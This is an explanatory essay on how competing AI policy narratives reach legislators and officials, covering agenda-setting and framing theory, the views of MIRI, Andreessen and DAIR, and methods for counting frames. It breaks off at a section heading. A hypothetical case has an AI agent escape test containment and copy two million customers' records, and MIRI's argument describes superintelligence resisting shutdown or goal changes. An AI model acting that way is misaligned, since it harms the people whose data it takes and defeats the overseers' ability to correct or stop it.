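# How arguments for caution and for rapid AI development reach policymakers

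## How issues and arguments reach policymakers: concepts and theories

Governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union are deciding how strictly to regulate artificial intelligence, and several groups want to influence their decisions. Some put forward a caution narrative, the argument that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or escape human control, so governments should slow its development, test it or regulate it. Others put forward an acceleration narrative, the argument that AI brings growth and national strength, so governments should remove obstacles to its development. Present-harm critics give bias, labour, surveillance and corporate power priority over the concerns of both narratives. All these groups want to reach the policy elite, meaning the legislators, ministers, officials, staff and close advisers who shape government decisions.

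Political scientists have studied contests of this kind since the 1950s, mostly over issues other than AI, such as nuclear power, crime, truck weights and company takeovers. They have developed theories to explain why governments take up some issues and not others, and who gets their way afterwards. The theories conflict in places, particularly about the role of money, and each yields a testable prediction about AI policy.

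### Agendas, frames and salience

Agenda-setting is the process by which people come to see some issues, and not others, as needing government action. Researchers distinguish three agendas. The public agenda is the set of issues ordinary people think important, the media agenda is the set journalists cover, and the government agenda is the set officials and legislators spend their time on. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) argues that researchers seldom check whether public alarm caused by news coverage then moves the government. Communication scholars mostly stop after measuring how coverage affects the public. A survey in which news stories make voters more worried about AI therefore doesn't show whether that worry influences policymakers.

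Policymakers also influence the media and the public. Reporters tend to match their coverage to disagreements among officials, a habit scholars call indexing, so a burst of AI stories may follow a quarrel in Congress instead of causing it. Public opinion also reacts to policy, tending to move right when policy moves left. Politicians get much of their information from the news, as Sevenans, Walgrave and Epping point out in *What draws political elites' attention and why*. Wolfe and colleagues think news coverage changes which problem, or which side of a problem, members of Congress pay attention to, but they doubt that it changes members' beliefs.

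A frame, as Entman (1993) defines it in *Framing*, presents an issue by picking out a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. One of his examples is American news of the cold war, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and American support for the other side as the remedy. The omissions in a frame matter as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions first with war probably later, and left negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait out of the debate.

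The best-known demonstration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it.

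In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) distinguish agenda-setting, which concerns whether people think about an issue, from framing, which concerns how they think about it. Forty newspaper stories about AI in a month help put it on the agenda whatever their slant. Scheufele and Tewksbury also complain that many supposed framing studies change the facts along with the presentation. This is easy to do with AI. Unlike the two descriptions of the disease programme, which were logically identical, a speech about engineered viruses and a speech about data-centre jobs contain different information, so an experiment that compared them would test the information as well as the frame.

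"Salience" has two meanings in this literature. For Entman, it is how noticeable or memorable a text makes a piece of information. For researchers who study business power, it is how important an issue is to the average voter compared with other issues, a definition that Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) quotes from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. A good briefing can make the dangers of AI salient to officials in Entman's sense while the issue stays near the bottom of voters' concerns.

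### Four levels of influence

A claim to have influenced AI policy can refer to four different achievements. Attention means that policymakers notice an issue or argument. Access means that they listen to the people making it, for example in a meeting or at a hearing. Position means that they take a public stand. Decision means that policy changes. Blocking a bill is also influence over a decision, even though it produces no new law.

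Evidence of influence at one level does not prove influence at another. A senator can invite a researcher to testify, agree on camera that AI is dangerous, and then vote against the bill. A company's lawyers can persuade one staff member to change a definition in a draft that few legislators have read, without the change being mentioned in any headline or speech. Agreement is also weak evidence of influence, because a minister who repeats a lobbyist's argument may have believed it before they met.

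Research on other policies supports distinguishing between getting an issue onto the agenda and getting a policy adopted. Wolfe and colleagues report that Michelle Wolfe modelled how US bills become law and found that media coverage affected how fast a bill moved but had no direct effect on whether it passed. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) say in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that a place on the agenda is necessary for major change but does not guarantee it, because decision-makers often weaken reform later. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) is largely about strategies for getting from the first stage to the second.

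### When change becomes possible

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government between 1976 and 1979 to find out why some subjects become prominent there and others do not. He conducted 247 interviews, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects officials are paying attention to, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects they are about to act on.

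Kingdon's theory has three mostly separate streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to regard as problems. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the national mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who restate the theory, describe a policy window as an often fleeting chance to join the three streams. Policy entrepreneurs do this by investing time, reputation or money in a proposal and looking for a problem to attach it to. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a window can open with a new problem, a new administration or a shift of mood. It can close because the crisis passes, the problem seems fixed, or nobody settles on a single proposal.

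Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often lurches to another problem before policymakers can work out options from scratch, so the solution may have to exist first. They add that most windows of opportunity close before anyone has used them. If this is right, the measures that pass after a serious AI incident should mostly be ones that somebody drafted beforehand, even if they fit the incident badly. Researchers can check this by finding out when the text of each bill was first written. A major law whose main provisions nobody had proposed before the incident would count against the theory.

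Policy windows are easy to identify in hindsight, because an analyst can treat a law's passage as proof that a window was open and its failure as proof that the window closed. Cairney (2017) complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars apply the approach superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. A fair test would have to identify the window before anyone knew whether a law would pass.

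Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who look at longer periods, observe that policy usually changes little for years and then changes sharply, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. They attribute this pattern to limited attention. Congress and the president can deal with only a few prominent issues at once, so thousands of others stay with communities of specialists. Where a single interest dominates such a community, it holds a policy monopoly, which consists of an institution in charge of the issue and a simple, attractive image that justifies the arrangement.

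Nuclear power is the classic case in Baumgartner and Jones's *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991). By their account, Americans in 1955 expected electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they were just as sure that nuclear power was dangerous and somehow devious. This change of image gave a say to people whom the specialists had excluded, and policy changed with it. Baumgartner and Jones followed eight issues over the twentieth century, coding press coverage, congressional records and regulatory data, so the pattern does not depend on one industry.

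Their evidence shows more clearly that changes happened together than which came first. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose at once. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say nobody can identify one of the three as the primary cause. But they think the institutions a government creates during such a surge of attention tend to outlast it. An AI safety office that a legislature sets up during a month of alarm could therefore have more effect than the alarm itself.

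### Where the fight happens and who joins it

A venue is any body with the authority to make policy on an issue, such as a court, an agency, a state legislature or a committee of Congress. Venues differ in their members, their habits and the arguments they find natural, so advocates who lose in one can try another, a practice known as venue shopping. If the theory holds for AI, advocates of regulation who fail in Congress should turn to state legislatures, and companies that lose in the states should ask Congress or the White House for preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws. Evidence that most losers tried the same body again would count against the theory.

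The other half of Baumgartner and Jones's theory, about how policy monopolies break up, fits AI less well. The United States has no single agency or committee in charge of AI, so there may be no monopoly yet, and several bodies may be competing to establish one.

Much of this goes back to E. E. Schattschneider, who told the American Political Science Association in 1957 that the outcome of a conflict depends heavily on how many people take part. Schattschneider's address, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, gives the example of a fight between Tom and Dick, which changes once Harry steps in, no matter what Harry does. The winning side therefore wants to keep the conflict private, while the losing side wants to bring more people in. Schattschneider called these moves the privatization and the socialization of conflict. The easiest way to privatize a conflict is to provide no arena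 for it, and no arena is neutral, because "organization is the mobilization of bias".

Schattschneider's theory predicts that whichever side of the AI debate is losing among specialists will recruit outsiders such as parents, trade unions, churches and artists, while the winning side will prefer expert groups and voluntary commitments. The two sides can switch roles as their fortunes change. A researcher could test this by listing each side's defeats and victories and checking whether new allies appear more often after defeats. If winners recruit outsiders as often as losers do, the scope of the conflict matters less than Schattschneider thought.

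Schattschneider also warned that the greatest danger to a cause is usually a bigger, unrelated conflict that draws away the public's attention and loyalty, rather than a direct attack by opponents. He considered nationalism the strongest such conflict. In AI policy, the obvious candidate is rivalry with China, which could push arguments about safety off the agenda without anyone refuting them.

People widen or narrow a conflict largely by telling stories about it. Michael Jones and Mark McBeth set out the Narrative Policy Framework in 2010 to study those stories systematically. In the framework, a policy narrative has a setting, characters (typically a victim, a villain and a hero), a plot, and a moral, which is usually the policy the teller wants. The framework predicts that losing coalitions will tell stories in which many people suffer so that a few can gain, while winning coalitions will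 tell stories in which many people benefit and only a few bear the burdens. Researchers can code texts for these elements and count them across hundreds of speeches.

The framework also implies that legislators will respond more to a story with a victim and a villain than to the same facts set out plainly. The idea is popular among campaigners, but *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff 2022) found in a field experiment on US state legislators that stories about AI were only as effective as technical information.

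### What business gains from quiet

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the opposite situation, in which almost nobody is paying attention. He examined the rules on whether one company may take over another against the wishes of the target's managers. Managers care a great deal about these rules. Because voters hardly care, political parties have little reason to develop expertise, so legislators and reporters defer to the people who have it, and the managers usually get the rules they want. Morgan and Ibsen, in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, quote the summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

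Applied to AI, this means that industry should do best while salience is low. The same should hold within a single bill, since some provisions attract more public attention than others. Companies should get most of what they want on how a law measures computing power or who may audit a model, and less on provisions that make the news, such as rules for chatbots that talk to children. If they do equally well on both kinds of provision, deference to their expertise does not explain their success.

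Evidence from outside AI broadly supports Culpepper. American Affairs describes a study in which Mark A. Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But business can also win when an issue gets public attention. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, cites a Swiss vote in which business associations united and helped defeat an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small and medium-sized firms.

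The later article adds two complications. Populist politicians attack experts and elites, which weakens the deference that quiet politics depends on. Powerful Danish unions also use quiet politics, not only businesses. By the same reasoning, researchers who warn ministers about AI in private meetings are practising quiet politics, and a decision that nobody noticed is not necessarily a victory for industry.

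George Stigler made a broader claim in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. Scholars now call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules serve the regulated industry rather than the public, although Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. He argued that an industry will usually prefer rules that keep rivals out over money from the state, because new firms will enter and claim a share of the money. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry.

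One of Stigler's tests concerned the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers with trucks wanted high limits, while railways wanted low ones, especially where they carried freight over short distances and trucks could compete. Across 48 states, the number of farm trucks, the average length of a rail journey and the quality of the roads together accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license occupations, gave weaker results, which Stigler called "not robust".

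On this view, the largest AI developers should favour licences, audits and other fixed costs that a start-up cannot easily bear, and should oppose rules that apply only to them. A company's public support for regulation does not show whether it wants protection from competition, because a company that sincerely feared catastrophe would also support licensing. The details of what it supports are more telling, because a company that wants protection should lose interest once a draft exempts its smaller rivals.

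Even this test is ambiguous, because Stigler also expected politicians to treat small firms generously. For example, US oil import rules gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, compared with 3.8 per cent for the largest. His article could therefore explain an AI law that spared small developers as well as one that heavily burdened them. An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, and that criticism seems fair.

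The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version, in which rules can do some good and still favour large firms (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs also led many smaller banks to leave the business. An AI safety rule could likewise reduce a real danger while protecting the companies that already lead the market, so evidence that it protects those companies would not disprove that it reduces the danger.

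Stigler and Culpepper disagree about whether campaign donations give business political influence. Stigler thought an industry must give political parties votes and resources, including campaign contributions, to get the policies it wants. Culpepper attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and the deference they receive, not to donations. Testing the two views against each other would require legislators whom AI companies lobbied equally hard but whose campaigns they funded unequally, and a vote on which those legislators could differ.

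### One incident, three committees

Suppose that an AI agent, during a company's own test, breaks into an online shop's systems and copies the records of two million customers. Even if everyone agrees on the facts, advocates can present the event to the US House of Representatives in at least three ways. The choice matters because of how the House divides its work among committees.

| Frame | Cause it picks out | Committee it suits | Remedy it invites |
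| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | A capable system got past weak containment | Homeland Security | Government tests before release, duty to report incidents |
| Consumer | A company was careless with other people's data | Energy and Commerce | Fines, compensation, a right to sue |
| Competitiveness | American developers lack safe places to test | Science, Space, and Technology | Public test facilities, voluntary technical standards |

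Each frame in the table fits the facts but leaves something out. The consumer frame doesn't address what a more capable agent might do next year, and the security frame mostly leaves out the customers. In the competitiveness frame, the company is almost a victim, and the remedy is to help it.

Advocates can try to influence which committee handles an issue. The Speaker refers a bill according to its subject, so its sponsors can write it around data protection or national security with a particular committee in mind, though several committees may still claim a share. In Britain, where the government controls most of the legislative timetable, the same three frames would mainly affect which department took the lead.

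Schattschneider would expect the company to prefer the competitiveness frame, because it keeps the matter among engineers and officials. He would expect people who want binding rules to prefer whichever frame brings in the most angry customers. But the consumer frame might win advocates of caution more support and still lead to the wrong remedy, because compensating people for stolen data does nothing to contain the next agent.

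A frame can also fail to persuade policymakers. Washington's policy specialists already know most of the arguments on their subject and share assumptions about what kind of issue it is. Wolfe and colleagues note that this limits how far anyone can reframe the issue. An advocate who presents the theft as an early warning of human extinction may find that the committee's staff have already classified it as a data breach.

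## What the competing narratives claim

Advocates who frame a single incident usually have a longer story about where AI is taking the world. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three such stories by reading one manifesto-like text for each. The text for caution is *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction. The text for acceleration is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The text for critics focused on present harms is a 2022 statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants technology to serve marginalised communities.

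The researchers asked the same questions about each text on four dimensions: the future it describes, the social order and values it favours, the role it gives science and technology, and how much power people still have to change course. MIRI expects catastrophe, Andreessen expects abundance, and DAIR wants to repair existing injustices. MIRI would give authority to governments acting together, Andreessen to markets and entrepreneurs, and DAIR to the communities that technology affects. Only DAIR treats refusing to build something as a legitimate choice in its own right.

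Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, meaning each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. They would prefer governments to watch what AI systems do in practice, run pilot programmes and revise the rules.

The charge of determinism seems unfair, at least to MIRI, which makes a conditional forecast and names the action that would change the outcome. A doctor does the same when warning that an infection will kill a patient unless it is treated. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in the AI policies of the European Union, Britain, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China, so the label does little to distinguish those policies from one another.

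One text per camp can show how a prominent version of an argument fits together, but not how many people in the camp accept that version. MIRI's text contains evidence that many don't. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively soon, but they also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who suggested 10 per cent over 20 years as a reasonable figure and on another occasion said more than 50 per cent. The comparison also doesn't show influence at any level, from getting policymakers' attention to shaping their decisions. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers.

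### MIRI's case for a worldwide halt

MIRI starts from the leading companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can do. Its researchers see no reason for progress to stop there, because computers that match people at a task usually go on to surpass them. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. AI could also speed up AI research. The result would be artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed people at everything, including science and war.

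MIRI expects such a system to pursue goals persistently, because customers want AI that can finish long projects, which requires working around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish already works around obstacles on the board, without hating its opponent. For a system with much wider abilities, an attempt to switch it off or change its goal would be another obstacle to work around.

Most of the argument depends on the next claim, that a superintelligence would have the wrong goal. Developers train a modern AI until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them other desires, such as a taste for ice cream. MIRI thinks testing does not solve the problem, because the way a system behaves when it cannot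 seize power reveals little about how it would behave when it could. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would use matter and energy that people need to survive.

MIRI blames the companies. It describes their work on alignment (giving AI the goals its developers intend) as minimal and says it often seems to be a "fig leaf to ward off regulation". OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded the team ten months later. But MIRI doesn't think better managers would be enough, because it doubts that researchers could tell a safe design from a lethal one even in a well-funded crash programme.

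MIRI wants a worldwide ban that lasts until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch", which means tracking specialised AI hardware, confining advanced work to a few monitored sites and agreeing on who can order a shutdown. MIRI hopes that people who reject the ban will still support the off switch, because it could also help in smaller emergencies, such as bots spreading misinformation during an epidemic. MIRI's governance team has also proposed a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say the treaty would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep the AI they already use safely.

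### Andreessen's case for speed

Andreessen sees stagnation as the danger. He argues that a society that stops growing turns to infighting and eventually dies. In his view, growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and it now depends on technology because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He argues that free markets organise a technological economy best, because people close to the buyer have the necessary knowledge, which never reaches a central planner. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of the value it generates, with the rest going to everyone else.

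Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". This holds only if AI saves more people than it kills, and he does not address deaths that AI might cause in his passage on AI.

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen blames pessimists. His list of enemies includes both "existential risk" and "tech ethics", as 404 Media reported, so in effect he groups MIRI, which works on existential risk, with DAIR, which works on AI ethics. The list also includes the "ivory tower", which Meyer (2023) quotes in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen thinks government should mostly keep out of the way, but he accepts that the wealth markets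 create should pay for basic research, welfare and defence.

In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, Rinehart (2024) makes a more careful argument for speed. He cites the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that a society might prefer caution because it keeps options open. Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck added that waiting also means giving up the returns society could have earned in the meantime. Rinehart concludes that if advanced AI reduces mortality, people should be willing to accept even large existential risks. He acknowledges the trade-off, but advocates of caution can use the same economics, because keeping options open is most valuable when a mistake is irreversible, such as extinction.

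### DAIR's case for refusal

DAIR is concerned with who decides what researchers build. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's account, it argues that funders, institutions and research habits steer AI towards the interests of powerful people, so that AI deepens existing inequality. To share control, it proposes that researchers pay community members to help choose the problem, design the study and publish the results. It also says researchers should be free to refuse to build a system that would do harm, even if it is technically feasible.

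Oldenburg and Papyshev quote passages that hardly mention government, yet they describe present-harm critics in general as supporters of regulation and say the critics' ideas informed the EU's AI Act. A guide to conducting research was a poor text for comparing what each camp wants from the state.

### What the opponents share

MIRI and Andreessen have more in common with each other than either has with DAIR. Both expect that AI will transform the world and that advances in AI will speed up further advances. Andreessen calls this an "intelligence takeoff", while MIRI uses the older phrase "intelligence explosion".

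Andreessen and MIRI even draw on the same economic principle, David Ricardo's comparative advantage, which holds that someone who is better at everything still gains by trading with someone weaker. Andreessen takes this to guarantee plenty of jobs in a free market, however good the machines become. MIRI replies that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it. People did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived, and they turned surplus horses into glue. MIRI has the stronger argument here, since Ricardo assumed that both sides respect each other's property. Andreessen and MIRI disagree about whether a superintelligence would do so.

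A study of podcast interviews suggests that this kind of disagreement is typical. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. On existential risk they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. The contradictions came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes, and rarely from claims about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

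Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of the experts who advise ministers. But if the pattern holds more widely, a minister would learn little by asking the two camps what AI can do today, and more by asking what each expects to happen next and what would change its mind.

Both camps also use rivalry with China in their arguments. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk and proposed that Western companies build as fast as they can. MIRI answers that nobody can win such a race, because whoever builds a superintelligence, democracy or dictatorship, will lose control of it. It therefore argues that rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, and that China would have to join the ban.

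In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri similarly argues that an AI race without safeguards endangers all the countries in it, but his argument does not assume that superintelligence is near. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling oversight in order to dominate AI.

*How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine, 2026) traces the idea of an AI race to the victories of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, over the Go champions Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. Two months after Ke's defeat, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the American space programme, and by 2018 *Wired* was writing about an AI cold war. Boine points out that the Chinese plan never mentioned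 the United States and that Canada had published a national AI strategy before China did.

Boine argues that the cold-war story made export controls seem natural and cooperation on safety seem naive. That is plausible, but American policy had other causes too. The congressional commission that warned in 2021 that America was unprepared also warned that the country depended on chips from Taiwan, which would have worried officials whatever story they believed.

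### Six factions instead of two sides

People who disagree about catastrophic risk from AI often agree on other questions about AI policy. In 2024 Rinehart noticed that J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator, and Lina Khan, a Democratic appointee who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, both supported open-source AI because they wanted more competition. Andreessen's access to policymakers once came through Democrats. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that when he published the manifesto he had influence with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, and was due to speak at Schumer's next forum on AI.

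Governments change position too. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation. Less than a year later, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the administration was assigning the same body to review AI models.

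*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts American AI politics into six groups. Kate Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, which published the guide and updated it three days after the November 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs are US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Gage objects to the habit of dividing them into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The table shows how that division applies to her factions.

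| Faction | What it wants, or its part in AI politics | Label for its super PACs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tech Right | Abundance through AI, with one federal law overriding state laws | Pro-innovation |
| AI Safety | Binding rules now for the most advanced developers, backed by both parties | Pro-safety |
| AI Populists | A challenge to the people who control AI, with Democrats leading it | Pro-safety |
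| MAGA Populists | Voters who turned against data centres, and Republican candidates whom both sides courted | None |
| AI Ethics | Influence on policy without election spending | None |
| Pragmatists | Work on the text of bills | None |

The "pro-safety" label covers two groups with different aims. The AI Safety faction fears what advanced AI could do, and much of its money comes from the AI company Anthropic. The AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI. They want to make the industry's money an embarrassment to any candidate who takes it, which would include money from Anthropic.

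A legislator who counts only two sides will misjudge which coalitions are possible. AI Populists and MAGA Populists both oppose new data centres, but they would not necessarily support a law on testing models for catastrophic risks, which many of their voters may never have thought about.

Gage's guide reflects one political organiser's judgment and covers only the United States. Even six groups may be too few, because an AI Safety faction that included both MIRI and Anthropic would contain people who want to shut down the main business of the faction's largest donor.

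### Whether safety talk serves the big AI companies

Andreessen accuses the largest AI companies of wanting regulation. In his June 2023 essay, published on the website of his firm, a16z, he borrowed a distinction that economists draw from Prohibition in the United States. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was harmful, while "bootleggers" supported the ban because they profited from illegal sales. The AI bootleggers, he wrote, are chief executives who would profit if government rules protected a cartel of approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source rivals. He added that academics and activists whose salaries or grants depend on AI panic are probably bootleggers too. In his view, the bootleggers usually win, and the result is regulatory capture.

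Andreessen's main evidence was that companies were asking for rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, as Fortune (2023) noted in its report on Andreessen's complaint that "hysteria" had reached Washington and Brussels. But asking for regulation does not establish a company's motive, and Andreessen also has an interest in the outcome, since his firm invests in start-ups and would gain if regulators left them alone.

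In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make nearly the opposite accusation, that companies use safety work to avoid regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that software can lower the cost of obeying the law. In their account, some techniques help companies avoid existing law. For instance, companies can argue that encrypted data no longer counts as personal data, and so escape privacy rules. Other techniques help companies influence future law. Yew and Judge count safety evaluations among these, meaning the tests that developers run to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities.

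They describe a circular argument about evaluations. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but call the science too young to support binding law. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commenting on SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, cited how young the science is as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the tests more respectable, which strengthens the case for voluntary promises.

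Yew and Judge argue that companies can use alignment techniques, as well as evaluations, to discourage binding rules. They do not claim that either fails. Some companies now use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, which can make it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong. The EU Parliament's archive unit has written that one such method "ensures" that an AI follows its rules.

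Their evidence is mostly companies' own statements, which show what the companies asked for but not whether any legislator dropped a rule as a result. Amodei may also have been right that the science was young. A company that sincerely believed this should accept binding rules as the tests improve, whereas a company that was stalling would keep calling the tests immature.

The industry's response to SB 1047 is a better test of the two accusations than anyone's speeches. If the largest developers wanted a cartel, they should have welcomed the bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, describes it as a modest bill requiring documentation and review only from the largest companies, for a narrow class of models. Yet much of the industry fought it hard, which supports Yew and Judge more than Andreessen. But Anthropic has since paid for election campaigns in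 favour of binding rules, while OpenAI's president has funded the opposing network. The biggest companies do not share a single interest in regulation, or at least do not agree on what it is.

Some advocates of caution reply that a rule covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train is hardly a barrier to new firms, because compliance costs little compared with training. MIRI's position is even harder to explain as protection for incumbents, because the ban it wants would end the leading companies' most important work. MIRI also agrees with Yew and Judge that companies' safety research can serve to keep regulators away.

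In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related accusation, that companies talk about human-level AI to create hype and inflate their value. Boine replies that OpenAI's founders set it up to build such AI, and that most of its early staff joined because they believed in the mission. This is a fair answer about the early staff, but it doesn't show what the company's lobbyists want now. Even a selfish motive would not disprove the danger, just as alcohol was harmful even though bootleggers profited from the ban on it.

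### What a debate about speed leaves out

Suppose a company's hiring software rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. An advocate of acceleration would worry that a new rule might slow the software's development. An advocate of caution would want tests of the most powerful models, but those tests probably wouldn't cover the hiring software. A present-harm critic would ask who chose the software, whether applicants can appeal, and whether employers should use such a system at all. The critic's questions aren't about speed, so they don't fit naturally into a hearing on whether AI development should go faster or slower.

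Many present-harm critics also reject the premise that the other two camps share. If a committee asks how soon superintelligence will arrive, a witness who regards the subject as marketing has to spend time disputing the question. MIRI's text does not discuss discrimination or working conditions. Experiments can test whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from such harms.

Evidence about the future would not settle some of the critics' disputes either. When Koçak and colleagues compared arguments about AI and human relationships, they found that values and definitions mattered more than in the debate over extinction. In one pair of arguments, Eugenia Kuyda cited measured reductions in loneliness among people with AI companions. Andrew Huberman objected that relief from an artificial partner might not be the good that the researchers meant to measure, which does not contradict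 the measurements themselves.

The critics also lack money for campaigns, so a journalist who follows election spending will seldom come across them. They have done better where officials base policy on how AI is used rather than how fast it develops. The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on uses it classes as high-risk, so an official applying it has to consider how a hiring system affects applicants, regardless of how near superintelligence may be.

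## Counting frames in the media, official documents and politicians' statements

To measure how far each narrative has spread, researchers usually count how often it appears in what journalists, officials and politicians say and write. These counts are good evidence of attention, the lowest of the four levels of influence, and sometimes of the positions politicians take. They are weaker evidence of access or decisions, because private meetings leave few public texts.

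### How to count a frame

Human readers normally work from a codebook, a set of rules that defines each category and settles awkward cases. For example, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reprints rules for sorting what people say in congressional hearings. Taking a position on a policy or asking a question just to embarrass a witness counts as opinion or grandstanding, while asking for an expert's view counts as seeking information.

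A politician's statement can fit several categories at once. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes a House hearing at which Representative Jill Tokuda told a witness that his testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats". She then asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. A coder could record her remarks as her own position, a request for information or politeness to a witness. Researchers therefore often have two people code the same texts and check how closely they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

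Searching for keywords takes much less work than reading each text. A program can search millions of articles for phrases such as "arms race", but it misses texts that use other words and picks up unrelated ones. For *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), Piper and Pearman searched news archives for "AI" and had to remove articles about Air India.

Language models can apply a codebook to thousands of texts and recognise a frame in unfamiliar wording, but the resulting counts depend on which model is used. Piper and Pearman asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the moral of each article and a few keywords that summed it up. Human raters judged 96 per cent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 per cent of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant, but the two models' rankings of the most common keywords showed only low to moderate agreement.

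All these methods require researchers to decide what to look for. Topic modelling reduces some of that need by grouping words that occur in similar contexts, and people then interpret the groups. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) applied it to 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets, and also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They concluded that there were three main debates about AI. One was about how developers create it, and another was about whether it is more like a tool or a mind. Whether to slow down or speed up AI was a central part of the third. So political scientists have not just imposed the division between caution and acceleration on the texts, though Anthis alone coded the interviews.

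### Testing who follows whom

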